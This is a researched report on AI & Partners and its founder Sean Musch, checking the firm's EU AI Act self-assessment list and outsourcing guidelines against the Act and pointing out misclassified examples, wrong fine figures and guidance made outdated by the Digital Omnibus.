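# Sean Musch and AI & Partners on complying with the EU AI Act

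## Sean Musch, his firm and the law they explain

Sean Musch is the founder and chief executive of AI & Partners, an Amsterdam company with a London office that helps businesses comply with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts duties on companies that build AI systems and on companies that only use them. Musch writes checklists, guidelines and short articles for both groups on what the law requires of them. Michael Borrelli, his fellow director, usually signs these texts with him, and Charles Kerrigan, a lawyer at the law firm CMS UK, often does too. Other texts appear under the company's name alone.

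Musch came to AI regulation from accounting. His speaker biography, The AI Summit London's *Sean Musch*, credits him with more than a decade in professional services, including five years as a "tech accountant", when he helped with a stock market listing in New York, and audit work for very large technology companies. It also mentions a background in film, art and design, but lists no legal qualification. Speakers normally supply such texts themselves, so this is best read as his own account. OneTrust's *A Complete Guide to the EU AI Act* introduces Borrelli as chief operating officer of AI & Partners, with over ten years in financial services, which does not suggest a legal background either. Of the three usual signatories, then, Kerrigan brings the legal training. He is not quite an outsider, since LinkedIn's list of people at AI & Partners included him in January 2025.

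### What the company sells

Directories describe AI & Partners mostly in the company's own words. On its LinkedIn page in January 2025, the company said it was founded in 2021 and had 11 to 50 employees, called itself "market-leading", and claimed more than three and a half years' experience of the AI Act. That would date its experience from roughly April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law. The Wealth Mosaic's *AI & Partners*, a supplier profile for wealth managers, repeats much of the same text. B2B Marketing Expo's *AI & Partners*, a sponsor profile, says the company is "recognised as a global leader in AI risk management" but doesn't say by whom.

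In its reports, AI & Partners says it "defends and extends the digital rights of users at risk around the world". That is the mission statement of Access Now, an international human-rights group, and it appears on the group's website. The rest of the passage also follows Access Now's text closely, but it changes "grassroots grantmaking" to "grassroots professional services" and cites an industry group instead of Access Now's conference, RightsCon. The passage is therefore not reliable evidence of what AI & Partners, a Dutch compliance company, does.

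AI & Partners' main product is a software platform called Orthrus. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Orthrus*, says the software searches an organisation's IT for AI systems, enters them in an inventory, gives each a risk level and keeps monitoring them. The entry names three risk levels (minimal, high and unacceptable), but the Commission's scheme has a fourth, "limited", which covers ordinary chatbots. It is unclear whether the software lacks that level or the entry just leaves it out. The OECD says it does not vet the tools in its catalogue, so a listing is not an endorsement.

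Orthrus used to go by the name European AI Scanner, according to Legaltech Hub's *AI & Partners*, and the OECD catalogue has a use case under the old name from August 2023, when EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Around the software the company sells services:

- assessments of a client's business against the Act;
- a scan for prohibited systems;
- the design of internal policies and controls;
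- a review before an audit against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI;
- training, online and in person.

The firm's pitch varies by audience. Legaltech Hub lists its target customers as corporate legal departments and law firms with more than 500 lawyers, while FinTech Connect's *AI & Partners* describes it as a supplier of compliance software to financial services.

### Where Musch and the company publish

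The longest texts are co-signed reports, including a self-assessment list from March 2025 and guidelines on outsourcing AI work. Kerrigan, Musch and Borrelli write shorter pieces for the weekly "EU AI Act Expert Series", each on one part of the law. An instalment from January 2025 covers the power of national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems, to demand documents and data. Musch and Borrelli have also contributed to other publishers' work, such as a OneTrust DataGuidance article on training AI models with personal data.

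The Regulatory Initiatives Grid is a quarterly tracker, and its fifth edition covered the last three months of 2024. AI & Partners said on LinkedIn that the grid lists initiatives from the EU institutions and from standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE, and that it covers civil liability and product safety law as well as the AI Act. A company can use it to see which initiatives are coming and who is behind them, but the information can go out of date quickly. The LinkedIn announcement highlighted the "long-awaited" AI Liability Directive, and a few weeks later, in February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw that proposal.

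AI & Partners' unsigned work includes *Ten Key AI Regulatory Hurdles* (2025), a slide deck that the company calls the first of an annual series. For each of ten topics, from bias to competition law, it gives a problem statement, some regulatory trends and about four actions. The company also responds to consultations. In late 2024 it sent the Dutch data protection authority its views on the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools. On LinkedIn, it comments on a wide range of AI-related subjects, including Californian law, the 2025 Paris summit and the World Economic Forum's list of global risks.

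Musch also speaks at trade events. At the AI Summit London, he had a roundtable on regulatory barriers in global AI governance on 11 June 2025 and a session titled "Why the EU AI Act Matters in the UK" the next day.

Web searches turn up no issue of a newsletter by Musch or AI & Partners. Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a biweekly from the Future of Life Institute, is a separate publication.

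### The commercial interest

AI & Partners sells the help that its publications recommend. The slide deck on regulatory hurdles advises companies to use compliance technology, run audits and appoint AI officers, and it ends with the company's email address, as does nearly every LinkedIn post. *Self-Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Musch, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025) advises readers to combine the list with "appropriate AI governance technology" and to partner with "AI governance practitioners".

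That document also ends with a notice that its sole purpose is to let the addressees judge the company's ability to supply "the proposed services". The notice was probably pasted in from the standard back page of a sales proposal, because it also has a clause about savings on National Insurance, a British payroll charge that has nothing to do with an AI checklist.

Anyone who sells compliance services benefits when the law looks broad, urgent and hard to follow without help. This interest suggests which mistakes to look for: a duty where the Act has only a recommendation, a deadline that is too early, or a fine that is too high. It does not make any particular statement false. The slide deck's statement that Article 9 requires risk management for high-risk systems is correct, whoever profits from it. Law firms have the same interest, and their briefings are standard reading in the field.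 Proskauer's *EU's AI Act*, a summary for British and American organisations, ends its ten points with one on "Proskauer support". The text of the Act is public, so readers can easily check statements against it.

The slide deck gives 72 hours as the Act's deadline for reporting a serious incident, but Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report without delay, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The 72-hour figure probably comes from EU data protection law, where it applies to data breaches. A company that relied on the slide would hurry needlessly in most cases and report a day late when the two-day limit applies, so a sales motive is a poor explanation for the error.

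A LinkedIn post from the same month makes an error more convenient for the firm, overstating what Article 50 requires. It says that providers of generative AI must educate users and deal with harm and bias before deployment. Article 50 covers disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking or labelling artificial content. A company that relied on the post would budget for work that this article does not require.

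### Who has duties under the Act

The Act gives most duties to two roles. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of that high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, and then takes on a provider's much heavier duties.

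Article 2 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are established. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output. It was therefore a relevant subject for Musch's talk in London.

How heavy the duties are depends on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, distinguishes four levels:

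- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans the practice. Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse for it, is an example.
- **High risk:** the Act permits the system under strict duties. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here.
- **Limited risk:** the Act mainly requires openness. A customer-service chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine.
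- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds almost nothing. Spam filters are the usual example.

The pyramid is a teaching device. The Act lists prohibited practices, defines high-risk systems and sets transparency duties, and these can overlap, so it does not assign every system to just one of four levels. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also be subject to the duty to tell applicants they are dealing with an AI.

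A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It is also high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. Deployers have fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

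The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the pyramid. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Their providers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The provider of such a model must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises all providers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance.

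### The fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties of providers and deployers, including the transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A separate article lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

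Under Article 99, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Sales material tends to omit this distinction. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000 for a prohibited practice, rather than €35 million.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union has changed the AI Act's deadlines since Musch and his colleagues wrote most of their guidance. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this was the first formal amendment of the Act, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later. According to the regulation's preamble, the high-risk rules were delayed because companies would have had to meet them before technical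 standards and national authorities were ready.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; the fines in Article 99 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
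| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

The Commission counts the newest ban as the ninth prohibited practice. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, counts it as two prohibitions, one for each kind of material, so sources differ on whether the law has nine or ten prohibited practices.

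Guides that give August 2026 as the deadline for recruitment or credit-scoring systems were correct before the summer of 2026, but the deadline is now sixteen months later. A provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, until it significantly changes the design.

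The Omnibus also changed some duties. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, a duty that AI & Partners promoted on LinkedIn in January 2025 as "no longer optional". Article 4 now calls for them to take measures that support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Machinery has largely moved out of the Act and into its own safety regulation. The definition of a safety component is also narrower. According to the preamble, a function that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety function. A 2025 checklist that was correct when Musch signed it can therefore be wrong today.

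## The self-assessment list, tested against the Act

The *Self-Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, which Musch and colleagues published in March 2025, is the fullest text on the AI Act that he has signed. The cover lists five people: Musch, Borrelli, Kerrigan, the lawyer and bioethicist Eva Dias Costa, and Helen Yu of Tigon Advisory Corp. Inside, it credits only Musch and Borrelli with preparing the document, and Musch alone signed the foreword. It is therefore unclear how much of the text the two lawyers checked, which matters because most of its mistakes are legal.

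### How the list works

According to the foreword, a mixed team should fill in the list: engineers, data scientists, legal and compliance staff, people from procurement and risk management, managers and end-users. A team that gets stuck should turn to a regulator, a lawyer or a specialist in AI governance.

The team works through four chapters, one for each risk level from unacceptable to minimal. Most topics have three or four questions and about three examples. Under employment and education, for instance, the questions and examples cover software that screens job applicants, tools that track staff productivity and systems that grade students. Annex III covers all three, so a company that starts with this topic gets the right answer.

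The list has no scoring and no rule for turning answers into a result. Some questions help to classify a system, such as whether it evaluates loan applications, and a "yes" to these means more duties. Others are about good practice, such as whether anyone has checked the training data for bias, where a "yes" is good news. The list doesn't label which kind each question is. In practice, readers have to classify a system from the examples, since only they tie a particular kind of system to a risk level. The glossaries don't help much, because they list terms such as "conformity assessment" without defining them.

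The document closes with five calls to action: assess the system, manage the risks, involve experts from several fields, align the system with the Act, and work with governance practitioners. None of them specifies a document the company must write or a deadline it must meet.

### The older list with almost the same name

The company abbreviates its list to SALTAI, which is ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, with an S in front. An expert group set up by the European Commission wrote ALTAI and presented the final version in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

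ALTAI does not sort systems by risk. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives seven requirements for every system:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

The self-assessment list (ALTAI) applies the same seven requirements to a spam filter as to a program that ranks job applicants. The online version produces a chart of how well the system meets each requirement, and some recommendations. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warns that completing the list does not guarantee compliance, even with those seven requirements.

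SALTAI's four chapters are headed "Requirement #1" to "Requirement #4", although they cover risk levels, which are not requirements. The label probably came from ALTAI, as did the phrase about organisations that develop, deploy, procure or use AI. SALTAI lists only the Act as a reference.

Sorting by risk is the better design for a company that wants to know its legal position, because its duties depend on the classification. An employer can't use ALTAI to find out whether its recruitment software is high-risk. But sorting by risk requires accurate examples, since one wrong example in SALTAI can give a company the wrong set of duties, whereas a badly worded question in ALTAI distorts only part of a chart.

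### An insurer's two systems

Suppose an insurer has one AI system that looks for fraudulent claims and another that prices life insurance. Both belong under the list's topic of financial services and credit scoring, where Musch and colleagues give two relevant examples of high-risk AI. One is "Fraud detection AI that identifies suspicious transactions", and the other is automated underwriting, or software that decides who can have a policy. Underwriting is the closest match for the pricing system, so the insurer would conclude that both of its systems are high-risk.

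Under the Act, the insurer has one high-risk system, its pricing model. Point 5(c) of *Annex III*, as the EU AI Act website reproduces it, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The fraud detector checks claims, which is a different activity, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) expressly exclude the management of health insurance claims from point 5(c). Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The fraud detector doesn't need that exception because it doesn't rate anyone's credit.

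The pricing model is also unlikely to qualify for the exemption in Article 6, which does not cover systems that profile people. A model that uses an applicant's age, health and habits to set a premium is profiling that applicant.

Whether fraud detection software is high-risk can depend on its design. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection, so if the insurer builds its fraud check into the pricing model, the combined system is high-risk. The check avoids that classification only if it is a separate system. For a bank, the draft guidelines apply the exception in 5(b) only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Under the same guidelines, anti-money-laundering software does not qualify for the exception, but it is not high-risk unless it also serves to assess creditworthiness.

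Some fraud detection is high-risk. In its draft examples, the European Commission places a system that flags suspicious applications for public benefits under point 5(a), because a flag can delay or stop a payment that someone depends on. SALTAI's example, however, is about transactions and is listed under financial services.

The underwriting example is also too broad. It isn't limited to life and health insurance, whereas the draft guidelines exclude motor and home insurance. A car insurer that relied on the list would prepare for rules that don't apply to its underwriting.

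The guidelines are not final. Adoption is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Hadjistyllis (2026) wrote in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the European actuaries' response, that the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. Since Annex III explicitly lists pricing, the doubt is probably about which statistical models count as AI. The fraud exception is in the law itself, so the final guidelines can't remove it.

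### Other examples at the wrong level

Several more of the list's examples do not match the Act:

| Example in the list | Level in the list | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in criminal investigations | Unacceptable | High-risk, where other laws permit it |
| Predicting political views from online behaviour | Unacceptable | Outside the ban, unless the system uses biometric data |
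| Face recognition to verify identity in police work | High | Outside the biometrics point of Annex III if it only confirms a claimed identity |
| Monitoring cyber threats in public networks | High | Not a safety component if it serves only cybersecurity |
| Optimising electricity distribution | High | High-risk only as a safety component |
| Learning platforms that adapt to performance | Limited | High-risk in schools and training institutions if they evaluate learning outcomes |
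| Music and film recommendations | Limited in one chapter, minimal in another | Normally minimal |

Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons. It does not ban its use in criminal investigations. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the current text of the transparency rules, exempts deployers from telling people about emotion recognition that the law permits for investigating crime. That exemption would make little sense if Article 5 banned the practice. SALTAI is also inconsistent here, since its high-risk chapter includes automated lie detection in immigration interviews.

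SALTAI lists recommendation engines for films and music as both limited-risk and minimal-risk AI. Both chapters include explanations of recommendations under the heading "Transparency Requirements". Article 50 covers artificial content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and systems that interact directly with people, but does not mention recommendation engines. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms to explain their recommendations to some extent.

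Most of these errors make the law look stricter than it is, which is defensible in a first screening. A small company without a legal department can go through its software in an afternoon and find out which systems a lawyer should review. If the lawyer then crosses off the fraud detector, the mistake has wasted an hour or two. However, the foreword advises users to seek outside help only if they have trouble with a question. An insurer that sees "fraud detection" in a list of high-risk systems would find the question easy and have no reason to seek help.

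A screening tool has to catch the serious cases, so errors in the other direction are worse. Adaptive learning platforms are one. Point 3(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A vocational college that relied on the list would treat such a platform as limited-risk and prepare only to tell students about it. (A language app for people studying at home is a different matter, because the point applies to educational and training institutions.)

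Musch and colleagues list school tools that monitor students' emotional states "without consent" as a banned practice. Article 5 has no exception for consent, so a school that collected signed forms from every parent would still break the ban, and this is the category with the highest fines.

The self-assessment list omits one of the Act's eight original prohibitions, the ban on building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The list also predates the Digital Omnibus, so anyone who still uses it has to add the new ban on certain sexual images, which applies from 2 December 2026.

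### Fines, liability and dates

SALTAI correctly gives the maximum percentage for a banned practice as 7% of worldwide turnover. For high-risk systems it gives "up to 6%", but the figure in Article 99 is 3%, as a table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* also shows. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that relied on SALTAI would expect a fine of up to €60 million, when the real maximum is €30 million. The 6% probably comes from the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which set a top fine of €30 million or 6% both for banned practices and for breaking the data rules for high-risk systems. The legislators later changed those figures.

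The list also refers to "strict liability provisions" that hold developers, distributors and users accountable. Strict liability means having to pay for damage even if nobody proves fault. The AI Act has no such provisions. Authorities enforce it through orders and fines, and it does not give victims a claim for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It applies to manufacturers and in some cases to importers and distributors, but not to a company that only uses the software.

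In the same chapter, Musch and colleagues describe the prohibitions as "strictly enforced", but in March 2025 the fines did not yet apply. The prohibitions became enforceable that August. A year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026).

Part of the document was also out of date when it was published. One page correctly puts the start of the bans in the past, on 2 February 2025, but three pages later the document says the Commission "will release guidelines" before that date. The Commission had already published them on 4 February, two days after the bans took effect, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The passage was probably left over from an earlier draft, and it made guidance that readers could already use look as if it was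 still to come.

### Questions the list does not ask

The list omits general-purpose AI models, which the Act regulates separately from the four risk levels. SALTAI puts chatbots, virtual assistants and content generators under limited risk and has no question about the underlying model. A start-up that trains its own large language model could complete every page and find only duties to inform users and label content. Providers of these models needed a warning, because the rules for them began to apply five months after the list appeared.

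The list also has no question about whether the company is a provider or a deployer. A bank that buys credit-scoring software and the firm that develops it would give much the same answers, although the developer has far more to do under the Act. For example, the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, but SALTAI assigns it to "developers and deployers".

The list also lacks a step for systems that fall under Annex III but qualify for an exemption. Article 6, in the original text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires a provider who considers such a system not to be high-risk to document that assessment before the system is sold and show it to the authorities on request. A ticked checklist without reasons would be weak evidence of that assessment.

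### The submission on emotion recognition

A few months before the list came out, AI & Partners told the Dutch data protection authority that the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education needed clarification. The authority had asked for views on 31 October 2024, according to the response from EPIC, an American privacy group, *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024).

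In an unsigned LinkedIn post about its submission, AI & Partners said it had warned of profiling, bias and excessive monitoring of employees and students. It said it had also asked for a clearer line between detecting emotions and identifying physical states, clarity on systems that might do both, and safeguards to keep medical and safety uses from turning into surveillance. Also responding, Amnesty International and eight other organisations simply advised banning emotion recognition at work and in education, in *Oproep tot input AI-systemen voor emotieherkenning op de werkplek* (2024).

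The Act's preamble already makes the basic distinction the company asked about. It counts happiness, sadness and anger as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that detects when a lorry driver is getting tired is not an emotion recognition system. It is harder to classify the cases the company called grey areas, such as a wristband that measures heart rate for safety but could also be used to infer stress.

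The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 settled some of this. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal blog post, explains that the guidelines extend the ban to employers who use such systems, to virtual workplaces and to the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. The ban does not cover monitoring the emotions of a call centre's customers. The guidelines also keep the medical and safety exception narrow, so general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. They came out seven weeks after the responses to the Dutch call, so the company's submission probably did not influence them.

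The Dutch authority published a summary of the responses, with next steps, later that month. Werner (2025) reported in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban in Workplaces* that the summary highlighted concerns about using AI to infer emotions. In April the authority opened a second consultation, on emotion recognition outside work and education. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives consumer devices and customer service as examples.

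Measuring a physical state can still be high-risk. In its 2026 draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission says that measuring fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if an employer uses the results to monitor or evaluate performance. Purely medical or safety uses remain outside the high-risk category.

AI & Partners had asked for the right distinction in its submission, but SALTAI, published three months later, does not include it. SALTAI asks whether a workplace or school uses emotion recognition "for non-medical purposes". The question does not mention physical states, and it omits the safety exception given in the introduction to the same topic. A haulage company with fatigue cameras could easily answer "yes" and conclude that it has to switch them off.

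### The claims of pilots and adoption

In the foreword, Musch writes that the list drew on stakeholder consultations, "pilot implementations" and feedback from regulators. According to the conclusion, companies in technology, finance, healthcare and public services are already using the list, and early adopters are demonstrating its benefits. The document names no company, regulator or pilot and gives no numbers or results. Because this document introduces the list, any early adopters must have used a draft.

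The pilots may well have happened, but a trial with a bank or an insurer should have exposed the error in the fraud detection example. Fraud detection is among the most common uses of AI in finance, and the point of Annex III that covers credit scoring contains the exception for it. The closing notice is also hard to reconcile with a guide for general use, because it bars everyone except its addressees from relying on the document "for any purpose whatsoever".

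## Guidance on buying AI from suppliers and opening it to inspectors

Kerrigan, Musch and Borrelli wrote guidelines, dated 11 December 2024, for companies that have someone else build or run their AI. The self-assessment list came out three months later. According to the accompanying summary, Futurium's *Outsourcing Arrangements* (2024), management stays fully responsible for the organisation and must provide adequate resources and oversee the risks. Outsourcing must not turn the company into an "empty shell" that can't operate independently. Critical functions, which are those that affect a company's risk profile or internal controls, need stricter rules, and suppliers outside the EU need special attention.

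In its LinkedIn announcement, AI & Partners also promised advice on contracts, audits, exit plans and over-reliance on a single supplier. Its *AI Outsourcing Compliance Assessment Framework (EU-ready)*, an unsigned online checklist based on the guidelines, has 20 sections. They include internal audit, access rights, data location, exit strategies and "sub-outsourcing", where a supplier passes work on to another supplier.

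Most of this is sensible advice for anyone who depends on a supplier. Very little of it comes from the AI Act.

### The banking guidelines behind the text

The model is a set of outsourcing guidelines for banks, investment firms and payment companies. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that works towards common supervision of banks, published them in 2019. The press release from the EBA (2019) makes the same points as the summary on Futurium, in the same order:

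| Point | Banking guidelines, 2019 | AI guidelines, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies outsource | New technologies and economies of scale | The same |
| Responsibility | Stays with the management body | The same |
| "Empty shell" | Lacks the substance to keep its authorisation | Lacks the capacity to operate independently |
| Suppliers outside the EU | Must not weaken compliance with EU law | Must not weaken compliance with the AI Act |
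| Critical functions | Stricter rules, because they affect the risk profile more | The same |
| Many clients relying on one supplier | A possible risk to the financial system | A possible risk to the "AI ecosystem" |
| Records for the authorities | From financial institutions | From users of high-risk AI systems |

The headings match too. The checklist's first eleven, from "Proportionality" to "Pre-Outsourcing Analysis", follow the EBA's order and skip only its section on banking groups. After that the match is looser. "Outsourcing Agreement" replaces the EBA's "Contractual phase", and risk assessment comes after the contract instead of before it. The checklist also lacks the EBA's separate headings for checking a supplier's suitability and for the right to terminate. Still, the likeness is too close to be a coincidence. Neither the summary nor the checklist's introduction mentions the EBA.

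Borrowing rules from banking is a reasonable start, since banks have long experience of depending on outside suppliers. But some of these rules make little sense in other industries. A bank needs a licence, and may no longer deserve one if it has outsourced everything. The AI Act doesn't license companies, so a retailer breaks no rule by buying all of its AI from suppliers.

The EBA also had a mandate from EU banking law to write its guidelines, and it could address them to supervisors as well as banks. Kerrigan, Musch and Borrelli had no such mandate, yet according to the summary, "competent authorities" must supervise outsourcing arrangements. The AI Act doesn't give any authority that task, and market surveillance authorities check AI systems rather than how a company manages its suppliers.

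### The European Commission's part

The firm's announcement made the guidelines look more official than they are. It began "AI & Partners and European Commission release", but the next sentence named only Kerrigan, Musch and Borrelli as the guidelines' creators.

The Commission's visible contribution was the website, Futurium, a discussion platform where members can share documents and comment on EU policy, according to its *About* page. Anyone interested in the future of Europe can join, including people who are neither Commission staff nor EU citizens, according to the Commission's *FAQ*. The guidelines appeared there as community content of the European AI Alliance, a forum with more than 4,000 members. To join the Alliance, people needed an EU Login account and had to fill in a form, according to AI4Europe's *European AI Alliance*.

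The European Commission's *Use Policy* for Futurium bans misinformation, harassment and unapproved advertising, and moderators can remove posts, but the policy has no procedure for approving a document's legal content. The Commission promises that it "will never edit the content of your post" on *Welcome to the Community Exchange Platform!*, the page for user posts in the Alliance's successor. It publishes its own news in a separate section. The Commission's *User content moderation*, a set of rules for all its websites, includes a model disclaimer that the Commission does not endorse visitors' views or advice.

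Some of these rules may be newer than the post, but nothing on the page suggests that the Commission commissioned, reviewed or adopted the guidelines. An accurate announcement would have said "published on a Commission platform". A purchasing manager who saw the announcement could easily mistake the firm's text for the official one, because Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write its own guidelines, including on Article 25, which deals with suppliers.

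### What the Act requires of a buyer

The checklist notes that the AI Act does not define outsourcing. In its example, the European Central Bank has a supplier develop AI to monitor liquidity buffers, the cash and easily sold assets that banks hold for emergencies. AI & Partners says such a system is likely to be high-risk because of its impact on people's fundamental rights. But Annex III lists specific high-risk uses, and monitoring liquidity isn't one of them. Its entry on credit covers the creditworthiness of people, not banks.

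Article 25(4) is the closest thing in the Act to an outsourcing rule. When the provider of a high-risk system buys components, tools or services for it, provider and supplier must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the supplier will give. This help must reflect the state of the art and enable the provider to comply. The Act leaves the details open, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

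Article 25 does not require audit rights for the customer, a list of data locations, limits on subcontracting or an exit plan. It also doesn't cover a company that buys a finished system and only uses it. That company is a deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26, which does not require a contract with the supplier. The Digital Omnibus did not change these rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online list of the amendments, has no entry for either article.

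### A lender buys a credit-scoring system

If a lender buys ready-made software to score loan applicants, the system is high-risk under Annex III. The exemption in Article 6 is not available because the system profiles people.

The lender's first step in the checklist is to decide whether credit scoring is a critical function. It almost certainly is, because inaccurate scores lead to bad loans. The lender then needs an outsourcing policy, a check for conflicts of interest, a continuity plan, a role for internal audit and an analysis before it signs. The contract must cover access rights, subcontractors and the location of data. Once the system is running, the lender monitors and regularly reviews the arrangement and keeps an exit strategy ready.

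The Act's list for the same lender looks quite different. From 2 December 2027, the lender must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it finds a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
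- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is making or helping to make the decision;
- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the result, under Article 27.

Under Article 86, an applicant who is refused a loan because of the score can also ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision.

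None of the checklist's 20 headings mentions AI, instructions for use, human oversight or telling applicants. A company could use the same headings to outsource its payroll. A lender that organised its compliance work around them could have a good exit strategy and still forget to tell applicants about the system.

Article 26 treats the monitoring duty as fulfilled if a regulated financial institution follows the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. A bank can therefore use procedures it already has.

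Much of the contract advice is also binding on banks, though not because of the AI Act. If the supplier runs the scoring system as an online service, the contract falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risk in finance. DORA requires terms on subcontracting, data location and termination, plus terms on audit and exit for critical functions. It began to apply on 17 January 2025, five weeks after the date on the outsourcing guidelines.

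The EBA has since started to replace its 2019 text. The EBA's (2025) consultation draft covers services other than IT, to avoid regulating IT suppliers twice, according to PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*. DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April 2026, with a possible delay. A bank that buys scoring software should therefore start from DORA and Article 26, and use the firm's guidelines at most as a reminder. Lenders outside DORA, which can include consumer credit companies without a banking licence, can treat the contract advice as good practice and adapt it to their size.

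### When the lender becomes the provider

The checklist has no heading on how Article 25 can turn a buyer into a provider, although this is probably the Act's most expensive surprise for companies that buy AI.

Rebranding is the simplest case, such as when the lender offers the scoring system to smaller lenders under its own name. The lender and its supplier can divide the obligations differently by contract.

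Modification is harder to judge. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, explain that a change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects either compliance with the high-risk rules or the system's intended purpose. They work in compliance and call the definition vague. A lender that merely raises the minimum score for a loan is probably still using the system as intended. If it retrains the model on its own customers' data, the answer depends largely on whether the supplier planned for that in its assessment, so the lender should ask before it signs.

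The lender can also become the provider of a system that was not originally high-risk. If its staff have a general AI assistant for research and start using it to decide who is creditworthy, the new purpose makes the assistant high-risk and the lender its provider. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers, excludes high-risk uses, according to Endal and colleagues. A bank that ignored such a term could have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the supplier's documents.

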